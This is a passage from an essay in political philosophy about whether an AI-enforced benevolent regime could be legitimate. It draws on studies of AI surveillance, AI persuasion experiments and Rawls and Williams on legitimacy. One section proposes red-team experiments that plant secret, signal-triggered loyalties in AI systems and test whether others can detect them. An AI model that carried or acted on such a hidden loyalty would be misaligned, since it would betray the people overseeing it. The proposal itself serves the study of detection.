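Courts can usually interpret the law without this danger because other people would not obey an outrageous ruling. If a supreme court announced that it was now the government, the army would probably ignore it. Hume's point about opinion applies here too, since soldiers and officials who can disobey an absurd ruling limit what any interpreter can do. The controllers would have removed those people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar most firmly advise searching in advance for as many difficult cases as possible, including absurd ones, and choosing rules that seldom fail badly. That should reduce surprises, though a regime that lasted for centuries would still meet some.

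### Rivals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the institution is already dominant. Much of their confidence depends on this, because many of the methods that keep a system loyal, such as constant resets, several layers of supervision and a ban on unfamiliar research, also make it less competitive. A world government could accept that disadvantage, but one country among many might fall behind less careful neighbours.

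MacAskill describes ways around this. A country with a small lead in AI might gain a decisive advantage if AI began to improve itself rapidly. Countries could also sign treaties that their AGIs enforced, provided each could verify how the other's machines worked. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that even a weak country could hold its territory indefinitely. He acknowledges that when defence had the advantage in the past, as in the age of castles, the advantage was temporary.

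The controllers would therefore need to become dominant, find partners they could trust, or be lucky with military technology. Even then, an attack on their computers might be the greatest danger. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control an institution would need, because a single hack might do more damage if power were highly centralised. Ten battalions of machines running the same software might all change sides in the same second, which human soldiers are unlikely to do.

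### What evidence would settle it

Experiments could test some of these doubts. One team could plant secret loyalties in AI systems while another tried to find them using weaker AI and incomplete records. If the second team usually succeeded, even when a loyalty was activated only by a rare signal, the controllers could have some confidence in their AI systems. Researchers could also run AI judges for years and regularly compare their decisions with those of fresh copies. The lock-in argument would be stronger if the rate of disagreement levelled off and weaker if it kept rising.

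A record without failures would be weaker evidence of an AI system's reliability than it seemed. As a rule of thumb, if no failure occurs in 3,000 system-years, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the annual failure rate is below one in a thousand. At that rate, a regime that depended on a single system would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century. But the calculation assumes that failures are independent and occur at a steady rate. A system secretly loyal to someone else would show no failures until that person gave a signal, and then every copy might fail at once. Ruling this out would require a reliable way to read a system's aims from its internal workings.

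The most direct evidence would come from a government whose soldiers, officials, workers and engineers had all stopped cooperating. Hume's claim would no longer hold if that government were still collecting taxes and repairing its machines ten years later. If it had to bargain with the engineers after a month, it would still depend on them, as emperors depended on the praetorian guards.

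## What AI surveillance has done for existing regimes

Several governments have bought AI to watch their people, though none has yet tried to rule through machines alone. China has used it long enough that researchers can measure some of the effects. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) puts the number of surveillance cameras in the country at 700 million, or one for every two citizens.

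### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest with records of government contracts. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. Among nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, they found 28,023 that police departments and other public security agencies had signed with facial-recognition firms.

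They first found that unrest leads officials to buy this technology. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely figures vary, the prefecture's purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

The places with the most unrest buy the most AI, which makes it harder to tell whether the technology works. A simple comparison could make AI seem to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather, such as rain and thunder, which helps to predict whether a prefecture will have unrest when there is unrest elsewhere in China. They tested whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

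Favourable conditions added about a quarter fewer incidents in a prefecture whose earlier purchases were one standard deviation above average. The reduction was about half where the police had bought more of both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no difference. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no clear difference either, so the result probably does not just reflect modern or well-run local governments.

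Although officials can't control the weather, they do choose what to buy, and a police force that buys facial recognition may also recruit more informers, who would not appear in the contracts. The main estimate is also imprecise. Its margin of error means the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

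*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, reaches a similar result with different data. It uses computer vision to locate cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compares their positions with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras by themselves reduced protests only within about 200 metres, and some protesters may have moved a street or two away. The paper's proposed explanation is that a camera discourages the people in front of it, whereas facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a crowd forms. Police in Moscow reportedly use it to arrest people on their way to demonstrations (Privacy International, *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests*).

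Governments that use AI surveillance still need people to make arrests. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. But China also employs many neighbourhood agents, whom Guo observed in Shaanxi province for *Under Watchful Eyes* (2024). They wear red armbands or vests, visit people the government considers a risk, and try to settle complaints. Many neighbourhoods score them out of ten each month. An agent loses one point for neglecting patrol records but up to five if a complaint turns into collective action. Guo found that cameras and agents both reduced protests, but only having more agents made complaints less likely to escalate into unrest.

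AI can also make these agents more dependable. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes the sociologist Han Zhang's study of 51,611 procurement contracts. Some cities track neighbourhood workers by satellite and make them upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Protests fell in the cities that introduced such monitoring. This helps somewhat with Hume's problem of how a ruler controls his guards, because guards who cannot shirk unnoticed are more useful. But the ruler still needs human guards. In 2025, Chinese police robots could identify suspicious behaviour but were not allowed to arrest anyone.

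### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that surveillance can strengthen a regime in some settings, but they doubt that AI can reliably pick out future opponents from a whole population. Suppose a system gives everyone a risk score from 0 to 100. If the police act on every score above 40, they will harass many harmless people, who may come to hate the government. If they wait for a score of 90, they will leave more real opponents free to organise. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They think better AI can change where the errors fall but cannot remove the choice, and that regimes therefore swing between tightening and loosening control.

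The main example is China's pandemic health code, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status. A red code could stop someone from travelling or even leaving home. The system put some people in quarantine by mistake, without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen accounts. That November, people in several cities demonstrated against lockdowns, many holding up blank sheets of paper. The government announced a broad easing of the rules on 7 December, while the police detained or pressured some of the protesters.

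These events support the argument only in part. The mistaken quarantines were errors of the kind that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, but in Henan the officials deliberately misused a system that worked as they directed, so a more accurate algorithm would not have stopped them. The November protesters were angry about the lockdowns themselves, and many would have been just as angry if every code had been correct. The protests do show that a system for tracking individuals can fail to prevent a crowd when large numbers of people share a grievance. Weber gives a stranger example from 2024, when tens of thousands of students took up cycling 65 kilometres by night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. The authorities had weeks of drone and camera footage but were still shocked by the size of the craze. Most of the students just wanted to visit Kaifeng, so searching for dissidents would have been little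 use.

In response to the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the law on head coverings. Many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

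The head-covering law is a useful test because a camera can easily see the offence. Good detection was not enough when so many people broke the law that the authorities could not or would not punish them all. Officials in the common fund had the same problem when they could collect only ten fines. But the Iranian regime survived the January protests despite the open hostility of millions, which is also a problem for the view that a government always needs most people's willing obedience. The regime still needed enough armed men who would fire on a crowd, so Iran provides no evidence about a regime whose machines could do that job.

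### How many innocent people a machine would flag

Anastasopoulos and Lian base much of their argument on the rarity of serious opponents. If ten people in a population of a million are real threats, a test that correctly classifies 99 per cent of both threats and innocent people will flag about ten threats and 10,000 innocent people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand will be a threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic.

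That is correct for a single test of fixed accuracy, but the police could apply a second test to the people who failed the first, and a third to those who failed both. The first might use messages, the second payments and the third movements. If the tests' mistakes are independent, each further test clears 99 per cent of the remaining innocent people.

| Tests failed | Real threats | Innocent people, if errors are independent | Innocent people, if 1,000 would fail every test |
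|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 1,090 |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 1,001 |

The last column assumes that 1,000 of the innocent people have some trait that causes every test to flag them wrongly. For example, a historian of revolutions might write to exiles, buy banned books and visit the sites of old uprisings. All three tests would flag her because of her research, and a fourth probably would too.

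The table also assumes that the ten real threats behave as they did before testing began, but they are more likely to leave their phones at home, pay in cash and use code words. If each test then catches only half of them, independently of the others, only about one of the ten will fail all three. The police could instead pursue everyone who failed at least one test. They would find about nine of the ten, but also flag nearly 30,000 innocent people. The calibration dilemma therefore returns, even though the tests are independent and each clears 99 per cent of innocent people.

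Whether better AI would help therefore depends on how correlated the errors are and how well people adapt. Anastasopoulos and Lian have good evidence of adaptation. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and people elsewhere have changed their slang or moved to private channels. But their claim that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach" is too strong, because they do not estimate how often separate sources of evidence would mislead a system in the same way. No test is perfect, but a ruler can tolerate one wrongly flagged person in a million.

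The harm also depends on what happens after the system flags someone. If officers visit 10,000 innocent people, all of them will know, but if an AI system rereads their files and clears 9,900, those people may never find out. Anastasopoulos and Lian object that checking by human analysts creates a backlog, but AI reviewers could reduce it. Language models already have some of the necessary skills. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), ordinary chatbots now offer functions that state surveillance tools use, such as classifying text and analysing social networks.

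Much of the enforcement in the test case would not involve prediction. The common fund's accounts record who has paid, so nobody has to guess from a citizen's friendships whether she is likely to withhold her 10. The calibration dilemma applies when the controllers want to stop a rebellion before it starts. They could avoid some of the dilemma by waiting until people broke a rule, if their machines were strong enough to deal with an open revolt.

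### Discontent that a ruler cannot see

People who fear punishment often hide what they think. A clerk who despises the president may hang his portrait in the office because everyone else does, without knowing that they despise the president too. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*. It can keep a hated regime in place for years, but it also keeps the ruler from knowing how many people would abandon him.

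In a hypothetical factory, a hundred workers differ in how readily they would protest. The boldest will protest alone. The second boldest will join only after seeing two people protest, the third also needs two, the fourth needs three, and so on, so only the boldest protests. If the second worker becomes slightly less afraid and is willing to follow one person, the third will join them, then the fourth, and soon all hundred will be protesting. The day before, the manager could see only one protester and might have thought the other ninety-nine were content.

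*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) explains that authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials can see and set up petition systems, because they want to know what people think without letting people find out how many others agree with them. AI might give these governments another way to learn people's opinions, by inferring them from what people do. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a dictator can use digital surveillance to identify the individuals who strongly oppose him.

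In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang expects repression to make the data used to train AI worse, because frightened people say less that is useful for an AI system to learn from. In an experiment and in data on Chinese censorship, Yang found that AI became less accurate at censoring as repression increased, especially during political crises. More data did not easily solve the problem, although information from freer countries helped. A world government like the one Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine could have no freer countries to draw data from.

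Xu and Yang may each be right about different people. Committed opponents have to meet, recruit and raise money, which leaves traces even if they are careful about what they say. Someone who is unhappy but waiting for others to act may leave none. Surveillance could therefore be good at finding organisers but poor at showing how many people would follow them. That would fit both the fall in protests where police use facial recognition and the government's difficulty in November 2022.

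The controllers would have less of this problem if they let people complain. A regime that can survive without endorsement has less reason to punish a woman for saying it has no right to rule. But to speak openly, she would have to trust that neither the controllers nor their successors would ever use her words against her, and a complete record of what she had said would make that harder to believe.

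### Whether good treatment would reduce the need for enforcement

China, Iran and Russia punish peaceful critics, so their experience is a poor guide to a regime that treats everyone well. Many of the protesters were angry about lockdowns, frozen savings and compulsory dress. The controllers would not need to impose any of these, so they should face less resistance. In the common fund example, officials who could collect only ten fines needed at least 59 of the hundred citizens to pay willingly, so ten fines would be enough if better treatment raised the number of willing payers from 50 to 60.

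Surveillance seems to have made Chinese local governments treat people worse. Xu studied the Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance system for the police that reached different counties at different times, and compared changes in counties that had completed the system with changes in those that had not. Surveillance increased arrests of political activists and spending on public security, and reduced spending on welfare, agriculture and other public goods. Xu argues that a dictator who cannot identify his strongest opponents has to keep everybody else content so that they will not join a revolt. Once he can identify those opponents, it is cheaper to arrest them and cut public services.

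The controllers mean well, so they might keep providing the services anyway. But effective surveillance would remove one selfish reason to provide them, and their successors might be less well-intentioned.

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts. People who thought the authorities had a right to their obedience reported breaking fewer laws, even after he controlled for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their opinion of the authorities depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair, not only on whether the decision had gone their way. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on this research to argue that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, because people also ask who gave it the right to decide.

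Later tests have given mixed results. Tyler's survey could show only that respect for authority and obedience go together, and the reason may be that law-abiding people think better of the police. In a randomised trial in Queensland, Australia, officers at some roadside breath tests followed a script that had them explain themselves and ask for drivers' views. Those drivers came away with a better opinion of the police. A similar trial in Scotland left drivers less satisfied. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research in 2017 and concluded that it had not yet established that fair treatment causes people to obey the law.

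If Tyler is right, the controllers could still gain something from fair procedures. Their AI system could explain every fine, consider objections of any length and correct its mistakes within minutes, which few human courts can do. But it could not give people any say in the rules. Tyler's respondents were judging the police and courts of a democracy, so we can't infer from their answers how much a courteous explanation would matter to someone who can never vote.

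People's view of surveillance also depends on what they think it is for. When Guo showed Chinese respondents a government message about using it to care for children and the elderly, their support for expanding it rose by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. In two survey experiments with more than 2,000 respondents, *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) found that support fell when people knew the state had repressive aims. Both results suggest that a benevolent regime could watch its subjects while provoking less resentment. But people in China have reason to be careful when answering surveys, and about 46 per cent of Guo's respondents had no interest in petitions or protests, so they may have felt they had little to lose from more surveillance.

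The effect that Tyler describes would also change the test case. It convinces people that the authorities have a right to their obedience, which is a large part of endorsement. The controllers would need less enforcement because fewer subjects withheld their support. Other subjects might obey simply because they were comfortable and did not want trouble. The controllers would need to impose just as few fines on them, but these subjects would have less reason to keep obeying after a bad harvest.

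## Whether support produced by the regime counts

Fair treatment might win the controllers some support even if they did not seek it. They could also seek support directly by giving every subject an AI adviser that argued for the regime. If the advisers succeeded, most people would come to believe that the controllers had a right to rule, and the regime would have the endorsement it had lacked. A Rawlsian would want to discount this support, but could not do so merely because the regime caused it, since Rawls also expects institutions to shape the people who support them.

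### Where a sense of justice comes from

In Rawls's account, children first follow the rules of parents they love, then do their part in groups whose members they trust, and finally come to care about principles of justice for their own sake. Many of them would have held different views if they had grown up elsewhere. If we dismissed every belief that a society had caused, we would also have to dismiss the allegiance of Rawls's citizens to those principles.

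Rawls takes up this worry in *A Theory of Justice*, where he imagines someone who wonders whether his moral feelings are only neurotic compulsions left over from childhood. Some feelings are like that. A man raised in a strict sect may feel uneasy at the theatre long after he has stopped believing that plays are sinful, though he has no intention of apologising or staying away. Rawls replies that citizens of a well-ordered society can defend their sense of justice, because their teachers gave them reasons as soon as they were old enough to understand, and followed principles that the citizens would choose under fair conditions. He concludes that their sense of justice is not "a compulsive psychological mechanism cleverly installed by those in authority".

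On this answer, support counts if people can now defend their belief on grounds that do not depend on whoever taught it to them. But a thoroughly indoctrinated person will also sincerely say that he would have chosen the principles he learned, so Rawls needs a test that such a person could fail.

### A subject who changes her mind

Suppose that Anna, who lives under the regime in the test case, thinks at thirty that the controllers have no right to govern her. She starts using the regime's free AI adviser for her taxes and her mother's prescriptions, and finds it patient and nearly always right. Over the next ten years, she often discusses politics with it and comes to believe that elections reward dishonest people and that the controllers' record gives them a right to keep governing.

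Rawls's *publicity condition*, which has three levels, offers one way to assess her approval. At the first level, citizens share knowledge of their society's principles and institutions, as they do in any well-ordered society. At the second, they also accept the general facts about people and society that support those principles. At the third, the full justification is available to anyone who wants to study it. Rawls hopes that a society meeting all three levels would be free of ideology in Marx's sense of false consciousness. False consciousness includes delusions, such as false beliefs that people need in order to accept their place in society.

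To apply the condition, somebody would have to tell Anna how the developers trained the adviser, what the controllers instructed it to do and what it left out. Suppose she falsely believes that every elected government in her country's history ended in civil war, and the controllers told the developers not to let the adviser correct her. If she would stop approving once she knew this, her support depends on a delusion. But if everything she had heard was accurate, and she learned only that the controllers had hoped to persuade her, she might reasonably continue to approve, since teachers also hope to persuade their pupils.

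Kant proposed a similar test for political maxims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on publicity explains that his test is purely negative, because a maxim that passes it may still be wrong. Rawls's condition has the same limit in Anna's case. She might learn that the controllers had designed the adviser to change her mind and be grateful for it. Ten years of conversation may have produced her gratitude as well as her approval.

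The controllers might also claim that Anna would still approve if she knew everything, and then keep the adviser's instructions secret. Outsiders couldn't check this claim, so her approval can be evidence to them only if the controllers disclose the instructions. But Rawls says that even full publicity cannot guarantee the absence of ideology, and he relies on freedom of thought and liberty of conscience to expose it over time.

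### Acceptance that power has produced

Williams (2005) sets out the *critical theory principle* in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*. It holds that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if that acceptance was produced by the coercive power supposedly being justified. He considers the principle sound but admits that it is hard to decide what "produced by" covers.

It clearly covers prisoners whose guards drill them until they praise the camp. Anna's case is harder, because her adviser never threatens her and she can end a conversation whenever she likes. We could say that power produced her approval if she would not have approved without it, but this reading could also disqualify the allegiance of citizens in many democracies. Those democracies compel parents to educate their children, who learn to value democracy at school and might not do so without that compulsion.

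Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, warns that people's acceptance of a regime may be "an artefact of power" and reports that Williams tested for this by asking whether the ruled would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. If the controllers switched off their machines tomorrow, Anna would still approve, because she is convinced. The question identifies people who approve only while they are afraid, but misses those whom the regime has persuaded. We could ask instead what Anna would think if the controllers had never had any power, but then she would never have had the adviser, and we would again disqualify the schoolchildren.

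On a better reading, support does not count if the reasons for it are circular. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, draws this reading from Williams's earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness*. People may take their instructors' word that their system is just, while trusting the instructors only because the system gives them authority. Anna reasons in this circle if she trusts the controllers on the adviser's word and her only reason to trust the adviser about politics is that the controllers certify it. Her experience with taxes and prescriptions gives her some reason to trust it about politics, but not much, because the controllers gain nothing by misleading her about her mother's pills. She could get out of the circle by comparing the adviser's political claims with sources that the controllers do not run. Pupils in a democracy can do the same when they read a foreign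 history of their country, so this reading does not disqualify their allegiance.

The principle also requires the power to be coercive. Aytac argues that a government can coerce readers indirectly by using force to close rival newspapers. The government then knows things readers do not, and can mislead them deliberately. By this standard, even a friendly adviser is part of a coercive arrangement if the controllers have banned the alternatives, but not if Anna chose it from twenty independent advisers.

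Aytac thinks Williams's original principle still condemns too much. A ruler might discriminate against one group and thereby lead members of another to identify with him and believe whatever he claims. His power has produced their acceptance, but Aytac denies that he dominates them, since he coerces only the first group. Aytac would therefore discount acceptance only if the ruler's power alone created it and he exercised that power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept his claims. This change is sensible if we want to know whom a ruler dominates. But it does not make the favoured group's approval better evidence that he governs well, so Williams's broader version is more useful for deciding what Anna's approval shows.

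The word "alone" also matters in Anna's case. She has a fair income and lives on a safe street, and she could cite both without the adviser's help. Power may have produced her belief that the controllers have a right to rule, but not her belief that they have treated her well.

### Rival views and the freedom to refuse

Williams says that liberals protect free speech in the first instance because people need to know whether the state is meeting the demand for an acceptable justification of its power. Without free speech, people's approval is little evidence of whether a regime is good. Suppose that 90 per cent of subjects would approve after ten years with the adviser, whether the regime was good or bad. Anna's approval would then give an outsider no evidence either way.

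Now suppose that subjects can consult rival advisers, and that 80 per cent would approve of a good regime and 20 per cent of a bad one. An outsider who starts by thinking that either is equally likely, and then hears that a randomly chosen subject approves, should raise the probability that the regime is good from 50 to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80 per cent.

Penalizing people who refuse to approve would weaken this evidence by encouraging preference falsification. Anna must also be free to switch off the adviser, or to use it only for her taxes, without losing anything else. Otherwise the regime could keep trying to influence the people who least wanted to hear from it.

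Anna could meet both conditions and still have a one-sided education. The controllers might allow a few critics to print pamphlets, knowing that hardly anyone would read them after talking with the adviser. How much competition she needs depends on how persuasive AI is.

### What experiments show about AI persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026 and later revised. They ran four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

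In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI persuader, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The middle column shows how much each human group changed participants' ratings, compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

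| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | Extra points when AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the human groups. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

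Much of AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. These last two findings are only correlations, because the experiments did not vary accuracy on purpose, but they suggest that Anna's change of mind is poor evidence that the adviser's arguments were good.

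Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the first three experiments to rate the proposals again, and 2,782 did. AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither canvassers nor AI had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

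A shift of two points on one policy is far from lasting allegiance to a regime. Someone can agree with a government's housing policy and still deny its right to govern. Rawls also thinks that citizens who have become withdrawn and cynical do not affirm the principles of justice, even if they never rebel. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers and then returned to ordinary life, where they could hear other opinions.

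But Anna talks to her adviser for ten years, and nobody has tested anything similar. The effect could vary enormously depending on how repeated conversations combine. Suppose she has one political conversation a month, and that AI's effect fades by the same proportion each month, leaving 14 per cent after ten months. If each conversation adds another 12.9 points, the total will level off at just over 70, enough to turn a firm opponent into a firm supporter. If each only restores what has faded since the last one, the total will stay at about 13. Anna also trusts her adviser, whereas the participants had no particular reason to trust that AI, and this might make her adviser more persuasive.

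### What the controllers would have to allow

For their subjects' approval to be good evidence, the controllers would have to publish the adviser's instructions and let independent experts check that they were the real ones. They would also have to allow rival advisers of similar ability, or limit their own adviser to human speed when it discussed politics, because a human critic writing 54 words at a time would otherwise be at a severe disadvantage. People would need to be able to refuse political conversations and criticise the regime without penalty, and someone outside the regime would have to poll them by secret ballot.

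The controllers could hold the ballot without sharing power, because its result need not bind them. But a group that ran a popular adviser, raised money for it and used it to argue for elections would closely resemble a political party, which the controllers forbid. They would therefore have to allow some political liberty to find out whether their subjects were content without it.

Irresistible enforcement does not by itself rule any of this out. The same machines that collect fines could protect critics from angry neighbours and vindictive officials. But as long as the controllers can reprogram the machines, critics have to trust the controllers and their successors. A secret ballot helps only if Anna believes it is secret. The independent experts also depend on the controllers, who can stop them from inspecting the adviser or publishing what they find.

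People's approval of a regime can therefore be informative even if they cannot resist its enforcement, provided the controllers cannot use that enforcement against speech, inspection or the ballot. Someone else would need enough control over the machines to prevent such use, so the regime would no longer be the one in the test case. Even if the controllers kept full control, a long record of restraint, such as fifty years and several changes of controller without harm to critics, would give people less reason to hide their opinions and outsiders more reason to believe what they said.

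## Whether a lasting benevolent regime would still lack something

Suppose the controllers keep such a record and their regime lasts three hundred years. Nobody goes hungry, critics publish what they like, and the machines keep working, but most subjects still deny that the controllers have any right to rule them. If the stability test were only meant to show whether a just society would last, it would be hard to see what these subjects' endorsement could add.

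One way to look for something else is to change the regime so that it meets one complaint at a time.

| Version of the regime | Who can change the rules | Complaint it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion (the original test case) | The controllers, as they please | None |
| Fixed constitution | Nobody | Subjects depend on the controllers' will |
| Responsive AI | An AI system that considers everyone's objections | Nobody can correct mistakes |
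| Just enforcers | AI systems that act from principles of justice | Nobody with power has a sense of justice |

### Controllers who could change their minds

Clara, a baker, wants to borrow money for an oven that will take twenty years to pay off. She can be very confident about how other people will behave, because the AI system catches burglars and customers who do not pay. All she knows about the controllers is that they have behaved well so far, and some of the people who will rule her in old age have not yet been born. If the yearly risk of abuse is constant, three hundred years without any let her be about 95 per cent confident that it is below 1 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, the chance that the controllers will behave well for the next fifty years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. The true risk may be much smaller, but she cannot tell that from the record.

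Clara is safe only while the controllers' aims stay the same, much as a church under a truce is safe only while the balance of power holds. The parties to the democratic settlement that Basu describes can punish one another for breaking it, but Clara can do nothing to the controllers, so in that respect she is worse off.

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) thinks that we should no more give AI systems the power to govern than "hand over the reins of power to a benevolent but capricious human dictator". He is arguing against the AI systems and assumes that nobody wants the dictator, but his reasons apply to both. He argues that when some people have power over others, even if they use it well, this raises objections from individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination. Good ends might outweigh these objections, but to answer them fully, the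 right people must use the power, in the right way, for the right ends. The controllers have the right ends, but no procedure limits what they do, and nobody gave them their position.

The word "capricious" matters because the controllers might be steady as well as kind. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of freedom as the absence of *domination*. On this definition, a ruler who could interfere with people arbitrarily dominates them even if he never does. Rost concludes that a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions. Lazar, in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), instead counts the *risk* of wrongful interference, partly because he thinks nobody could eliminate the mere possibility. If Clara's risk fell from one in a hundred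 a year to one in a million, she would be almost free of interference by Lazar's measure, although Pettit's definition would still count her as dominated to the same degree.

Lazar's measure seems better suited to the question of assurance, since before she signs the loan, Clara needs to know how likely the controllers are to ruin her. But on his account, a tiny risk would answer only the objection from freedom. She would still have less power than the people she lived under, and no part in shaping her society.

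Good character alone would not give her that assurance. The Romans sometimes appointed a dictator in an emergency, for six months at most, to preserve the constitution, not alter it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the office's success partly to the fact that a dictator would have suffered politically for staying on. The controllers may all be as public-spirited as Cincinnatus, but their subjects have no way to make them suffer politically for staying in power.

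### A constitution that nobody can change

The controllers could remove the risk by giving up their discretion. Suppose they write a constitution that protects incomes, worship, speech and fair trials as well as they know how, but does not provide for elections. They then assign AI systems to enforce it, and they destroy their own means of changing the text or the machines. If the lock-in argument is right, this could work, and Clara could sign her loan without wondering what the next controllers would be like.

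A citizen of such a regime would have to live with any mistakes its authors had made. The Swiss constitution of 1848 declared all Swiss equal before the law, and for more than a century the authorities read this as compatible with giving the vote only to men. In 1957 the council of Unterbäch, a mountain village, let women cast ballots in a national referendum on whether women should have to serve in civil defence, but the authorities refused to count them. About two thirds of the men who voted in a 1959 referendum rejected votes for women, and in 1971 about two thirds approved. An enforcement system that kept enforcing the original reading would still be preventing women from voting today.

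A society that is stable in Rawls's sense returns to justice after departing from it. A machine that enforces a fixed text has the same effect only if the text is just and remains so when circumstances change, because the machine restores whatever the text prescribes.

A rough model shows how much this could matter. Each society has an injustice score, where 0 means none. The society with the fixed constitution starts at 3. A second society starts at 10, but its citizens remove half of the injustice present at the end of each decade. In both societies, new circumstances add 2 points per decade.

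| Years | Fixed constitution | Society whose citizens correct it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 | 7 | 4 |
| 30 | 9 | 3 |
| 40 | 11 | 2.5 |

The second society settles near 2, while the first gets steadily worse although nobody ever breaks its rules.

The model assumes that citizens improve things, but they may make them worse. If a majority came to hate a minority, a constitution that nobody could change might be the minority's best protection. Some democracies have partly accepted this argument. Germany's constitution of 1949, for example, forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity. But it protects only a few principles in this way, and elected legislators can correct the rest.

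Citizens can correct a law by voting and campaigning, or by breaking it. In section 59 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls calls civil disobedience "one of the stabilizing devices of a constitutional system", even though it is illegal. He defines it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. He thinks it suitable mainly against clear and serious injustices, after normal appeals have failed. The protesters address the majority's sense of justice, and their willingness to accept the legal penalty helps show that they are sincere. If they persuade the majority, the law changes and society becomes more just. The women of Unterbäch did something close to this, though nobody can say how many men they persuaded.

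Perfect prevention would end civil disobedience, but perfect detection would not, because protesters act openly and expect to be caught. A fine of 10, even if certain, would not deter many people who were ready to go to prison. *Governing the Algorithmic City* contains a thought experiment about Pre-Emptopolis, a largely virtual society whose software makes it impossible to break the rules. Meta has already done this with one rule. In its virtual world Horizons, the software keeps avatars about four feet apart, so users do not have to be told to keep their hands off other people's avatars. Nobody in Pre-Emptopolis can steal, commit an assault or send a forbidden message. A woman who wanted to cast an illegal ballot there could not do so, and there would be no uncounted ballots to argue about. Lazar doubts that anyone could build such a place with existing technology.

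Even if people could still break the law, protesters under the fixed constitution would have nobody to persuade who could change the rules. If they convinced every other subject that a rule was unjust, the machines would still enforce it. Rawls wrote about civil disobedience in a nearly just democracy, where protesters can appeal to an electorate that has final authority. He thought that more militant resistance might be justified elsewhere, but under a locked constitution it would have no hope of succeeding.

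Someone must therefore be able to amend the rules. If the subjects can, they have political liberty. If the controllers can, Clara is in the same position as before. The remaining possibility is to let the AI system amend them.

### An AI system that considers objections and amends the rules

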